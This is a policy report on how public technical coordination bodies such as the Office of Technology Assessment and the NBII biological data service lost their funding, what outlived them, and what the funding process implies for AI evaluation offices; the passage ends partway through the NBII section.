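# Why public technical coordination bodies lose their funding, what survives them, and what this means for AI evaluation institutions

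## What technical coordination bodies do and how their public funding ends

A technical coordination body is a publicly funded organization that provides shared data, identifiers, standards, tests or assessments to many users, mostly in other agencies, companies, universities or foreign governments. These bodies tend to be small and are usually part of a host agency, a larger department or institute that funds them from its own budget. Governments have closed some of them outright and stopped funding others without repealing the laws that authorize them. A few have found another source of funding. Since 2023, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have set up offices whose work includes evaluating AI models, and these also depend on public funding.

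### Four kinds of body

A data service collects records, checks them and publishes them under common identifiers. GenBank, the DNA sequence collection at the US National Institutes of Health, gives every sequence an accession number, so laboratories and journals in different countries can be sure they are referring to the same record.

A standards body maintains measures or specifications that others build to. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, maintains the country's measurement standards and ensures they agree with those of other nations, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a budget hearing.

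A technology assessment office studies the likely effects of a technology and reports to lawmakers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has had a unit for this since 2019.

An evaluation program runs the same tests on many systems so that others can compare the results. One example is the Commerce Department's AI evaluation center ("the US center"), which is part of NIST. Its staff test American and foreign AI systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security.

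The products of these bodies stay useful for very different lengths of time. A catalog that takes in new records every day is out of date within weeks of its last update, while engineers can use a sound measurement standard for decades. An assessment is complete when it is published but becomes outdated as its subject changes. A test loses much of its value once developers have seen the questions. The same funding cut can therefore hurt users of one product immediately and barely affect users of another for years.

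### Why wide use does not bring secure money

Suppose a database costs $5 million a year to run and 1,000 organizations each gain $20,000 a year from it. Together they gain $20 million, but no single organization would pay $5 million for a $20,000 benefit, and if the data are open to everyone, each does best to wait for the others to pay. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it arises whenever *nb* > *c* > *b*, where *n* is the number of users, *b* is the benefit to each and *c* is the total cost.

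Taxation is the usual remedy because it makes everyone pay, but the free-rider problem then recurs in the budget process. A user who gains $20,000 from the database has little reason to spend time lobbying for it when somebody else might. The whole cost appears on one line of the host agency's budget, while much of the benefit goes to people who have never dealt with the agency.

That line is also tiny. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* totals $77.341 billion, $670 million less than the year before. For the same year the administration requested $27 million for the US center, equal to about one dollar for every $2,900 in the bill. Cutting so little saves almost nothing, which protects the line slightly, but it also means that few people with power over the bill will work to defend it.

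The free-rider argument is a reason to expect thin budgets, but not closure in any particular year, since the benefits are just as scattered in the years when the money arrives. The argument is weaker for a body with identifiable customers it can charge, which an open database lacks. The Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that advise small manufacturers, does have such customers. According to the House Science Committee, the administration wants to end the $175 million a year that NIST spends on the partnership and put the centers on "an entirely self-supporting basis". This is conceivable because the centers already collect fees and state money to match the federal share, although doing without that share would be much harder than matching it.

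### How money reaches a small body in the United States

The process starts with an authorization, a law that creates a body or permits spending on it without supplying any money. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, traces the separation of policy laws from money laws to rules that the House adopted in 1837 and the Senate in 1850. A small body can operate without its own authorization if its host has broad enough authority. The US center was operating this way when members of Congress proposed to write it into law. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would do so and would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The committee's bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to act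 within 60 days of enactment. Another House bill, H.R. 8516, would create the center only "subject to the availability of appropriations" (text reproduced on the website Bill Sponsor).

Authorizing an amount does not guarantee that Congress will appropriate it. In the House, the authorized amount also acts as a ceiling, because members can object to any appropriation above it, although the House can waive the objection. The committee's bill would authorize $20 million for the center, less than the $27 million the administration requested. If enacted, a bill meant to secure the center could therefore give opponents a procedural argument against appropriating more than $20 million.

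An expired authorization, on the other hand, does not necessarily end a program's funding. The requirement for an authorization comes from House and Senate rules, and Saturno explains that if Congress appropriates money without one, the appropriation is normally a sufficient legal basis. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* lists such programs every year. The Congressional Research Service has said that conceptual and methodological problems prevent it from compiling its own authoritative list.

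The next step is the appropriation, the law that supplies the money, usually for one year. Congress considers twelve regular appropriations bills annually and divides the money among accounts. NIST has three. The account that covers its laboratories, its standards work and the US center received $1,249.2 million in fiscal 2026. The center's share was about $11 million, less than one percent. Unless an appropriations act sets another period, agencies normally cannot make new commitments with the money after September 30, when the fiscal year ends. A Congressional Research Service study of how to read these acts gives the example of an agency that signs a contract on October 14 and cannot charge it to funds that expired two weeks earlier.

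An appropriations act often sets funding only by account, so a small program's name and dollar amount may appear only in the committee report that accompanies the bill. Aherne (2023), in *Appropriations Report Language*, gives the example of a House health bill for fiscal 2023. The bill put $225,060,000 into one account for birth defects and disabilities, and only the report divided that sum among particular purposes. Members of Congress and outside groups write to the appropriations subcommittees every year to ask for such language. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a request of this kind, asking the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee to fully fund NIST's AI work.

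Report language does not bind an agency as a statute does. A federal court found in 2020 that the FBI had no duty to produce a report that only an explanatory statement had called for. The Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress can give the allocations in such a statement legal force by referring to the statement in the act itself. Agencies mostly comply even without that reference. Appropriators can punish an agency that ignores report language by writing the limits into the next act, as a House committee threatened to do in its report for fiscal 2021.

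Congress rarely finishes its appropriations bills on time, so it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies, usually at or near the previous year's rate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025), Congress used at least one in all but three of the 49 fiscal years since 1977, and since fiscal 1998 the stopgaps have lasted 118 days a year on average. They normally forbid agencies from starting new activities. Lawmakers can write in exceptions, known as anomalies, but a small body has to compete with much larger claimants for one.

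Fiscal 2027 began under a continuing resolution that the House passed on September 1 and that runs to December 11 (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). By the end of November, lawmakers expected to need another, perhaps into February or March (Trapnell 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The resolution's formula multiplies last year's amount by the fraction of the year it covers, here 72 of 365 days. If NIST holds the US center to its 2026 share, the center has about $2.2 million for that period, compared with $5.3 million at the requested level. Agencies under a continuing resolution may put off hiring, contracts and travel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interim Continuing Resolutions (CRs)*.

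Some continuing resolutions last the whole year, as the one for fiscal 2025 did. Aherne notes that these stopgaps typically come without report language, and the older reports may not fit the new totals. A program named only in a report then depends heavily on how its host divides the account.

The last step applies where an agency pays an outside operator to do the work. Many service contracts run for a base period followed by option periods. *Common Contracting Options and Considerations* (Ford, 2019) quotes the federal definition of an option as the government's "unilateral right", so the operator cannot insist on an extension. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 17.2*, the contracting officer may exercise an option only after finding, among other things, that funds are available, that the government still needs the service and that extending is the best way to get it.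 For services other than information technology, the base and option periods together normally may not exceed five years. The officer should consider the government's need for continuity, but the rule does not mention outsiders who rely on the service.

### The British alternative

In the United Kingdom, the Treasury runs a spending review every few years and sets each department's spending limits for several years at once. The June 2025 review fixed day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and investment budgets up to 2029–30. Parliament still votes on the money annually, but a government with a majority does not expect to lose that vote. Multi-year budgets are not guaranteed, though, and the 2019 and 2020 reviews each set day-to-day budgets for a single year.

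A British body therefore faces fewer dates on which its money can run out. But the settlement belongs to the department, and ministers and officials decide how much of it a small unit gets and can change that amount between reviews. A backbench member of Parliament cannot add money to the budget to save the unit, because only the government may propose spending. An American body can lose its money on more occasions, but more people can restore it.

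### Five ways the money ends

| Ending | Who acts | What happens to the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The legislature, by passing a law | It disappears |
| Defunding | Whoever controls the budget, by withholding the money | The law or order stays in force |
| Expiry under a sunset clause | Nobody; a date passes without renewal | It lapses, or only the permission to spend does |
| Non-renewal of a contract or grant | An official at the paying agency | The agency keeps any duty it had; the operator loses the work |
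| Absorption or renaming | Usually the host agency or a minister | Another unit takes it over, often in altered form |

A body's mandate here means the tasks it is told to do and the legal force of that instruction. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* notes that the US Office of Technology Assessment still has its statute, although Congress defunded it in 1995. Saturno states the general rule that a failure to provide enough money does not repeal an agency's duties, but the agency generally may not pay for them out of funds meant for something else. A defunded body is simpler to revive than one whose statute has been repealed, because it needs only a new appropriation.

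The effect of a sunset clause depends on what it covers. The Congressional Research Service, in *Authorization of Appropriations*, distinguishes the authority to run a program from the permission to appropriate money for it, and the permission can expire while the authority continues. The expiry date matters far more if the clause covers the body itself or a fee that pays for it.

Absorption and renaming are the hardest cases to classify, because a new name may change nothing or may conceal that the original work has ended. The budget, staff list and assigned tasks are better evidence than the name.

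### What can outlive the organization

When a coordination body loses its funding, its legal mandate, function, data, software, methods, staff and user community can survive separately. A mandate costs nothing to keep, so it can remain in law for decades without funding. Data, software and written methods are cheap to copy if the license allows it and someone copies them in time. But a copied dataset immediately starts to go out of date unless someone pays for curation, the continuing expert work of checking, correcting and updating it.

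Staff knowledge is easier to lose. Staff know why a record looks wrong or which test result to distrust, and much of this is never written down. Once they take other jobs, a successor (an organization that takes over some of the functions, data or people) has to work it out again. Users can stay organized longer if they have their own conference or working group, and they may then find the money for a successor to continue the work.

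Cases as different as a measurement office and a software catalog can be compared by asking who could end the funding and what users still had a year after it ended. The answer to the first question should be a particular office or vote, since "the government" might mean a majority of Congress or one contracting officer. For the second, a year is long enough that leftover funds and volunteer effort have often run down. A website that still loads but has added no new records for twelve months is counted as having kept its data but lost its function.

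## The US Office of Technology Assessment, defunded in 1995

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a small congressional agency created by law in 1972, laid out policy options on new technologies for lawmakers. Members of Congress both used its work and voted on its funding, so its closure can't be blamed on budget officials who had no contact with its users.

### What Congress created in 1972

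In the 1960s many members of Congress felt that they were judging the executive branch's technical programs on the executive branch's own advice. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained in 1963 that committees often took testimony from the scientists who had devised a program and would spend its money. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, traces OTA to this complaint and to the environmental worries of Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee and wanted early warning of technology's side effects. Critics of the idea called it "technology arrestment". Other members feared that a new office would take over committees' powers. OTA's sponsors promised both groups that it would supply information and make no policy. Kunkle argues that Congress then controlled OTA so tightly that the office mostly answered requests and did little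 independent monitoring.

The act put OTA under a Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties in each chamber. OTA's director was a nonvoting member. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board set policy, appointed the director for a term of up to six years, and could dismiss the director early. A separate advisory council, with ten members from outside government, reviewed OTA's work at the board's request.

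OTA could start an assessment only if a committee chair or the board requested it, or if the director proposed it after consulting the board. A chair could forward a request from the committee's senior minority member or from a majority of its members, but ordinary members of Congress had no right to request one. OTA's staff then defined the question, usually with help from contractors and a panel of outside experts, and gathered evidence. After peer review, OTA published the assessment with several policy options but no recommendation. Committees and the public received it at the same time.

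According to the Congressional Research Service, OTA produced about 750 publications, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Its appropriation grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, though Congress took back $650,000 of the 1995 amount during the year. The law capped its staff at 143 employees. Federal budget documents show 197 for fiscal 1994, probably because the count had begun to include contractors, which may be why some accounts of the closure describe an office of about 200 people.

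### The 1995 decision

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994, taking the House for the first time in 40 years. Kunkle reports that their leaders announced a plan to eliminate OTA as part of the larger aims of the Contract With America, their campaign program. The Senate Republican Policy Committee suggested that the Congressional Research Service could take over many of its duties. Coates, in *Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, writes that the leaders said they wanted to show they would shrink the government by starting with Congress itself. The House did not formally appoint its members to OTA's board in 1995, so the senators ran the board alone in the office's last months.

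Ron Packard, the California Republican whose subcommittee wrote Congress's own spending bill, argued for closing OTA on the House floor on June 21. He said that several agencies were producing similar studies and reports, while admitting that OTA had "done a good job". His committee's report directed the Congressional Research Service or the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to take over any function that Congress still needed. It also named the National Academy of Sciences, universities and private institutions as other sources of advice.

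Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, tried to preserve OTA's work with an amendment that would have closed the office and moved most of its money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service. Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican who supported the amendment, told the House that it would cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduce the budget from $22 million to $15 million.

Accounts conflict on whether the House adopted the amendment. The Congressional Research Service's history of OTA states that it did not pass. But the Senate Appropriations Committee, reporting on the same bill that summer, wrote that the House had adopted an amendment transferring OTA's functions to the Service. The committee was working from the House's bill, so its account is probably the right one. It opposed the transfer, arguing that the two organizations had different methods and governance and that a merger "would substantially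 harm" the Service. If the House did adopt the amendment, the rescue ran into trouble partly because senators wanted to protect the Service.

Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat, argued in the Senate for continued funding. He said that GAO employed auditors and accountants, that the Congressional Research Service was busy with members' daily questions, and that both were likely to face cuts of their own. President Clinton vetoed the first version of the bill on October 3 because Congress had funded itself before finishing the rest of the budget, an objection unrelated to OTA. Congress passed an identical bill within a month, and he signed it on November 19. The law provided $3.6 million for an orderly closure, but it neither transferred OTA's work to another agency nor funded the office to continue. OTA's funding ended in February 1996.

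### Testing the complaints against OTA

Others had raised Packard's complaint about duplication before OTA existed. A 1964 House staff study recommended making better use of existing sources of advice instead of creating a new agency. In 1979 Jim Sasser, the Democrat who chaired the Senate subcommittee that funded OTA, said colleagues often told him that it repeated other agencies' studies. But in 1978, after two years of oversight hearings, a House science subcommittee had found that no other legislative body could do OTA's job.

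If other bodies had been doing the same work as OTA, assessments should have continued after 1995, but for the most part they did not. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, found that the number of reports Congress requested from the National Academies rose from the usual 22 or so per two-year Congress to 59 in 1997–98, then fell back by 2001–02. The Congressional Research Service continued to answer most questions in hours, days or weeks, and in 1999 it spread most of its science analysts among other units. GAO did not publish a technology assessment until November 2002. The other agencies covered many of the same subjects as OTA, but they did not produce long, peer-reviewed studies of options for Congress.

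This evidence also raises a problem for OTA's defenders, because Congress could have kept ordering such studies from the National Academies and chose not to. The reason may have been cost and delay, but it may also have been a lack of interest in the studies.

OTA was slow. A full assessment generally took 18 months to two years, and Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House Science Committee, wrote in 2001 that reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. Supporters pointed out that OTA's staff also gave briefings, testimony and interim papers while a study was under way. Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic representative from New Jersey, noted in 2006 that many of the old reports were still useful, though their lasting value did not help a committee that had to vote before a report was finished.

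Some of the proposed replacements, however, were no faster. Blair, by then an executive at the National Academies, told a House committee in 2006 that the Academies' own studies also took 18 months on average. Negotiating the contract could add six to nine months before work began. The Congressional Research Service was much faster, but only because it did a different kind of work.

The accusation of bias rested heavily on a dispute over a 1984 OTA background paper about using directed-energy weapons in space to stop missiles. Its author, Ashton Carter, later became secretary of defense. The paper was skeptical of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. That year, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of political bias and of disclosing sensitive information. Experts from the missile-defense program and Los Alamos National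 Laboratory disputed the paper's technical accuracy. OTA's director, Jack Gibbons, had three analysts review the paper, and they commended it and advised against withdrawing it. The Heritage author considered these reviewers unsympathetic to missile defense from the start.

The same Heritage study described OTA's quality controls as broadly equal to those of GAO and the Congressional Budget Office. Its main concern was papers that OTA's board had neither requested nor reviewed. That is a reasonable criticism of OTA's design, because a board split evenly between the parties cannot vouch for work it has not seen. Others complained about the choice of topics. The reporter Donald Lambro wrote in 1980 that many studies followed Senator Edward Kennedy's interests. None of this shows that OTA's work as a whole was politically biased, but the suspicion persisted after the office closed. Physics Today's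 *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) reports that Bill Posey, a Florida Republican, brought up the 1984 Heritage paper at a House hearing in December 2019.

The complaint that OTA served a narrow constituency is the hardest to answer, because the act gave twelve board members and the committee chairs control over almost everything the office did. In 2019, Representative Mark Takano, a Democrat, and Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced nearly identical bills to revive and reform OTA that would have let any member request an assessment and get quick briefings without the board's review. Coates observes that OTA's reports usually influenced Congress indirectly, through constituents and journalists who had read them. A representative who read an OTA finding in a newspaper benefited from the office, perhaps without knowing it was the source.

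Critics had other complaints, including contract overruns in the 1970s and too little room for the views of ordinary citizens, whom European bodies such as the Danish Board of Technology consulted directly. Packard's speech relied on the argument that the office duplicated work done elsewhere.

### Why Congress chose OTA

One explanation is the leadership's own, that closing OTA was a symbolic saving. The sum was trivial in the federal budget, but Congress's spending on itself was an inviting target. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) shows that this spending reached 0.48 percent of discretionary spending in fiscal 1995, the highest share since at least 1976. In the same year Congress also defunded the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small advisory body that had no part in the dispute over missile defense. This suggests that the new majority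 was looking for small agencies to close, and that OTA's reports were not the only reason it was chosen. But symbolism cannot explain why Houghton's plan failed, since that plan would also have abolished the agency and saved about a third of its cost.

Partisan hostility helps explain why OTA in particular looked expendable. Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina had said in 1988 that it had lost any pretense of objectivity. But the two members who led the effort to save OTA in the House were Republicans, and Packard praised its professionals while proposing to close their office. Hostility probably made some members glad to see OTA go, but it wasn't the reason most members gave or needed.

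A shortage of users is the explanation that best fits the evidence. When control of the House changed, every committee there got a new chair, so OTA lost all the House members entitled to order its studies in the same month. Their successors had spent years in the minority and had less experience of using the office. The Congressional Research Service found no bill to revive OTA in either of the next two Congresses, from 1997 through 2000. Republican control does not explain the lack of bills, because Holt introduced one in 2001, when Republicans still held the House, and 87 members signed on. If many offices had missed OTA's work badly in 1996, someone would probably have introduced a bill sooner. The pledge to cut Congress's own spending meant that something had to be cut, and few members had a personal reason to object when it was OTA.

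### What remained after the closure

Congress left OTA's statute in force, and it still provides for the board, the rules for requesting assessments and the power to obtain information from executive agencies. But the 1995 act also referred to OTA's "abolition" and disposed of its records, computers and library, so the Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers who fund a revival might want to state their intent explicitly. They would also have to appoint a new board, which would have to find a director to hire the rest of the staff.

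A revival of this kind can work. Congress restarted the Administrative Conference in 2009, 14 years after defunding it, with $1.5 million, and had raised its funding to $3.1 million by fiscal 2019.

Almost all of the reports survived. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit research group, put them online in its *OTA Archive*, sorted by year (1974 to 1996), title and topic. Princeton University also hosts material about the office, including Kunkle's history. After OTA closed, congressional committees could still read its reports on older technologies but could not order studies of new ones from it.

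OTA's staff dispersed and took their expertise with them. Packard had predicted that they could do the same work at other agencies, but without Houghton's transfer, no agency took them on as a team. Blair, for example, moved to the National Academies, wrote a history of OTA and testified to Congress in 2006 and 2019 about how to replace it. He could still share his knowledge with anyone who asked, but he no longer had an OTA staff or budget.

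### Attempts at revival

Holt's 2001 bill to revive OTA would have authorized $20 million a year, and he tried again in 2003 with 65 cosponsors. In 2007 Senator Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, included $25 million a year for OTA in an energy bill. No committee sent any of these early bills to the floor.

Supporters then asked for less. In 2011 Holt proposed an amendment adding $2.5 million for OTA to Congress's spending bill, paid for from a fund for historic House buildings. He and later Takano offered similar amendments in other years, and all of them failed. The 2016 amendment lost 179 to 223 and would have passed if 23 members had switched their votes.

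Congress came closest to reviving OTA in 2019, after Democrats had regained the House. The House approved $6 million to begin rebuilding the office, but the final spending law for fiscal 2020 left the money out. Physics Today reported that negotiators instead added $40 million to GAO's budget, part of it for more science and technology staff. The magazine attributed the defeat largely to a review by the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that Congress had commissioned to study its need for scientific advice.

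That review recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service. Its panel members later said they had never evaluated whether to bring OTA back, because Congress had spent almost two decades building up GAO's capability instead. One of them, Michael McCord, told a House committee that Congress had consistently declined to revive OTA for 25 years, which raised doubts about whether support would last. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since each year that Congress didn't fund OTA became another reason not to fund it. But McCord also had a practical concern that an office restarted by a narrow majority could lose its funding again when the majority changed.

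### The function moves to GAO

GAO took on OTA's function gradually and without a comparable law. It set up a small technology center in 2000. The next year congressional negotiators directed it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, which became a report on using biometrics, such as fingerprints, for border security. Support was erratic after that. In 2004 the House rejected an amendment that would have given GAO $30 million for an assessment center, and a Senate committee told GAO to take on only topics that the leaders of both chambers supported. For fiscal 2008 the two chambers agreed on $2.5 million.

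GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, with none between April 2005 and July 2010. OTA's total of 750 includes many shorter papers, so comparing the two totals would exaggerate the loss. Still, an average of about one assessment a year was a small replacement for an office that had employed 143 people.

The pace changed after congressional negotiators urged GAO in 2018 to create a more prominent office for this work. In January 2019, GAO announced its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which started with 49 staff and planned to grow to as many as 140 if Congress asked for enough work. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 technology assessments since 2019, some still in progress, on subjects from fusion energy to forensic algorithms. The team also writes two-page summaries for readers who cannot wait for a full study, which partly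 addresses the old complaint about slowness.

It is less certain whether an audit agency can do all of OTA's job. McCord told the House that GAO is fundamentally designed to look back at how programs have performed. The American Action Forum, a policy research group, objected in 2018 that GAO's reports contained few policy options. GAO has since responded on both points. Its assessments now offer policy options, and in 2025 it began a series of papers on emerging technologies.

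GAO's remaining weakness is legal. As of 2020, Congress had given it no statutory authority specifically for technology assessment and had relied on non-binding guidance in committee reports.

### The fight over GAO's budget

Congress placed technology assessment inside GAO, a much larger agency with many more users. This also tied the work to GAO's disputes over other matters. GAO also judges whether a president has unlawfully withheld money that Congress appropriated, and since 2025 it has repeatedly found that the Trump administration did so. The White House budget office replies that GAO, as part of the legislative branch, has no authority over the administration.

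In June 2025 House Republicans proposed $415.4 million for GAO in fiscal 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure* (2025). That was $396.5 million, or 49 percent, less than the year before. A House subcommittee approved the bill 6–4 along party lines. Democrats called the cut retribution for GAO's findings against the president, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025).

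Senate Republicans rejected the cut. The Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill without it by 26 votes to 1, and the full Senate passed its version by 81 to 15 (Washington Examiner, *Senate appropriators reject House cuts to congressional funding for Capitol Hill operations*). The law enacted in November 2025 gave GAO $811.9 million, the same as the year before.

The House Appropriations Committee tried again in May 2026. It voted 34 to 28 to give GAO $611.9 million for fiscal 2027, a cut of 25 percent. The bill would also bar GAO from suing over withheld money unless both chambers first passed a resolution allowing the suit. The committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Legislative Branch Appropriations Act* (2026) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, David Valadao, defended the bill as a way to reduce unnecessary spending and concentrate on core responsibilities. Democrats tried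 to restore the money but lost the vote 27 to 33. The lawsuit provision would save almost nothing, which suggests it had another purpose. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO 2026) points out that GAO has filed only one such suit since the budget law took effect, against President Ford.

POGO told the appropriators in a letter that the House figure would eliminate about 1,000 jobs, or close to 30 percent of GAO's workforce. The technology team could bear more than its share of the cuts, although the House did not target it. Brown told the Senate that GAO gives first priority to work that Congress has formally mandated, which takes up about half of its effort. An assessment that no law requires would be easier to postpone.

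GAO's appropriation has stayed flat since fiscal 2024 while salaries and prices have risen, so the same money supports fewer staff. Even the 5.9 percent increase that GAO requested for fiscal 2027 would support 3,210 staff, 10 percent fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024.

On November 12, 2026, Senate Republicans published a draft bill that would give GAO $860 million, almost what it had requested, with no limit on lawsuits. Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, describes the draft as part of an effort to restart negotiations with the House before the current stopgap funding expires. The two chambers are about $248 million apart. Lawmakers expect another stopgap, which could leave the decision to the next Congress, when Democrats take power.

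Control of GAO is also in dispute. Its longtime head, Gene Dodaro, has retired, and Brown is its acting leader. By law, a bipartisan panel of lawmakers should recommend at least three candidates to the president, but *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) reports that this process collapsed. The administration chose Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office, which has been contesting GAO's findings. A Senate committee had advanced his nomination by December 1. *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Thom Tillis, the Republican senator who sponsored the 2019 bill to bring back OTA, is keeping the nomination out of a planned group vote on nominees, so the Senate would have to consider it separately.

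## Two US environmental data services: one closed in 2012, one revived outside government in 2025

A data service needs constant upkeep, unlike OTA's finished reports. The US Geological Survey (USGS), the Interior Department's science agency, shut down the National Biological Information Infrastructure (NBII) in January 2012, and its parts scattered. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather and climate agency, retired its database of billion-dollar disasters in May 2025. Less than six months later, a nonprofit was publishing new figures from it.

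### A federation of biological databases

In the early 1990s, museums, universities, state agencies and companies all kept data on American plants and animals in different formats, often on computers that outsiders didn't know about. In 1993 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended linking these collections in a federation instead of moving them into one central store. *Integrated Science for Environmental Decision-Making* (Cotter, Frame and Sepic, 2004) describes how USGS did this. All three worked on NBII, so their account is favorable.

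USGS left the data with their owners and paid to connect them. Teams called nodes did most of the work. Some covered a region, others covered a subject such as fisheries or bird conservation, and a few maintained common standards and software. Before listing a source, a node's staff checked whether it was scientifically credible, likely to stay available and suited to NBII's purpose. The program asked owners for a standard description of each dataset, known as metadata, with details such as how the data had been collected and whom to contact. NBII gathered the descriptions in a clearinghouse and let users search its holdings from one website, the portal. A highway planner could look up salamander surveys along a proposed route, read the metadata to judge whether a survey was good enough, and follow a link to the university that held the records.

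The clearinghouse grew from 6,600 descriptions in 2003 to 29,170 in 2007. More than 200 organizations belonged to the federation. Cotter and colleagues estimated that partners contributed three dollars in money or work for every dollar NBII spent, a total of $18 million in fiscal 2003. They counted this sum as the program's benefit, although it measures what partners contributed rather than what users gained.

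NBII had a weak legal basis. According to Cotter and colleagues' history, it grew out of policy statements and expert recommendations and had no founding statute. The closest equivalent was Executive Order 12906, which President Clinton signed in 1994. The order directed federal agencies to help build a shared network of geographic data, and NBII's clearinghouse became the biological part of that network. Congress also made distributing biological information part of the Interior Department's mission in a 1994 spending law, and it funded the nodes late in fiscal 2000. None of this required USGS to keep a portal running, so the administration could end NBII by requesting no money for it.

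### From $7 million to zero

In February 2011, the Obama administration proposed cutting NBII's funding from the $7 million it had received in 2010 to nothing in fiscal 2012. The Office of Management and Budget's *Terminations, Reductions, and Savings* (2011) called the program helpful but "duplicative" of other efforts to gather similar data, such as data.gov, a website that lists federal datasets. It added that users could still get the data from the organizations that owned them.

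A 2005 federal review had reached the opposite conclusion. *Detailed Information on the US Geological Survey*, published on a White House website, assessed NBII's parent program, which included three other activities and received $20 million to $23 million a year from 2007 to 2009. The review rated the program "moderately effective" and accepted that no other national effort did the same job. Data.gov did not exist in 2005, so the budget office had some reason to change its mind. But the two services overlapped only partly, because data.gov covered federal datasets, while NBII also covered universities, states and private groups.

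The American Institute of Physics's *FY 2012 Request for U.S. Geological Survey* (2011) shows the requested total for USGS rising by $6.1 million over 2010, to $1,117.8 million. The administration was choosing among programs, and it wanted more money for Landsat satellites.

Congress then began the cut early, taking $3.8 million from NBII, more than half of the 2010 amount, in its full-year continuing resolution for fiscal 2011. On June 3, 2011, Kevin Gallagher of USGS announced on NBII's website that the program would end. Congress did not pass the 2012 spending law until December, so USGS was preparing to close NBII based on a request that lawmakers could still have rejected.

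Lawmakers rejected several other USGS cuts. The same list of terminations included a water research program that supports institutes in the states. Representative Betty McCollum of Minnesota expressed deep concern about losing it at a March 2011 hearing, according to the American Geosciences Institute. Congress restored $6.5 million for the program, close to NBII's whole budget. AIP's *FY 2012 Appropriation for U.S. Geological Survey* (2011) reports that Congress also restored $998,000 for preserving geological data, but does not list NBII among the restorations. The water program had its own law and institutes in members' home states. NBII also had partners across the country, but most had other sources of money and would survive without it.

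NBII's own users were lukewarm about it. On June 15, 2011, the Ornithological Council, the Ecological Society of America and other scientific groups wrote to the director of USGS, in a letter that Davies (2011) posted on an ornithology forum. They said that inadequate funding "and other factors" had left NBII far short of its goals, and that USGS could put the money to better use. They asked USGS to save parts of NBII, including the bird conservation node and a node that tracked wildlife diseases such as avian influenza, and to keep paying for two jobs that supported shared databases of museum specimens. The letter is strong evidence that users valued some of NBII's services far more than its portal. It may also have made the closure easier, since it conceded that the money could be better spent.

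### What happened to NBII's parts

USGS reviewed each application and invited other organizations to take over the ones it could not keep. Information Today's *A Year of Exceptional Budget Challenges* (2012) describes the results, which fall into four groups.

| Outcome | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| USGS switched it off | Aquatic Biota Survey Database; Houston water quality maps; a search tool for bird data | USGS had no money or staff left to run it |
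| A partner kept it | Montana State University's butterfly site; a Southern California biogeographic system | The partner did not depend on NBII money |
| USGS went on funding it | The taxonomic system ITIS; the Gap Analysis Program; vegetation mapping; a metadata clearinghouse | It had separate funding |
| Libraries copied it | Public pages of nbii.gov | Librarians and volunteers captured them before the shutdown |

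USGS went on funding three programs that had belonged to the same parent program as NBII. The Integrated Taxonomic Information System (ITIS) is a standard reference for the names of North American species, used to check whether two databases describe the same animal. The Gap Analysis Program maps where species live and compares the maps with protected land to find species with too little protection. The vegetation program classifies and maps plant communities in national parks. In a notice reproduced in Huber (2012), *Termination of National Biological Information Infrastructure (NBII)*, USGS told users that the three programs "remain funded activities".

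The budget line that paid for an activity seems to have mattered at least as much as its usefulness. The surviving programs may have lasted because they produced original data, while NBII mostly helped people find data that others had produced. But NBII's wildlife disease node also produced original data. It combined federal, state and tribal surveillance of wild birds for avian influenza, a task set by a national plan. USGS still warned of a "direct and immediate impact" on the node, because its money came through NBII.

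According to NBII's termination page, anything with an nbii.gov address would become unreachable at that address, including tools that ran on a partner's own computers. A partner could move its database to a new address, but links to the old address in older papers and on other websites no longer worked.

### Why copies of the website were not enough

Library staff rarely get warning that a government site will close. This time they had seven months' warning, but few noticed. Grotke (2012), who led web archiving at the Library of Congress, wrote that colleagues had asked about saving the site only in the last few weeks. Scientists were also slow to hear about the closure. In *Termination of the National Biological Information Infrastructure program*, Lawrence (2011) told a coral-reef mailing list on October 6 that he had only just learned of it.

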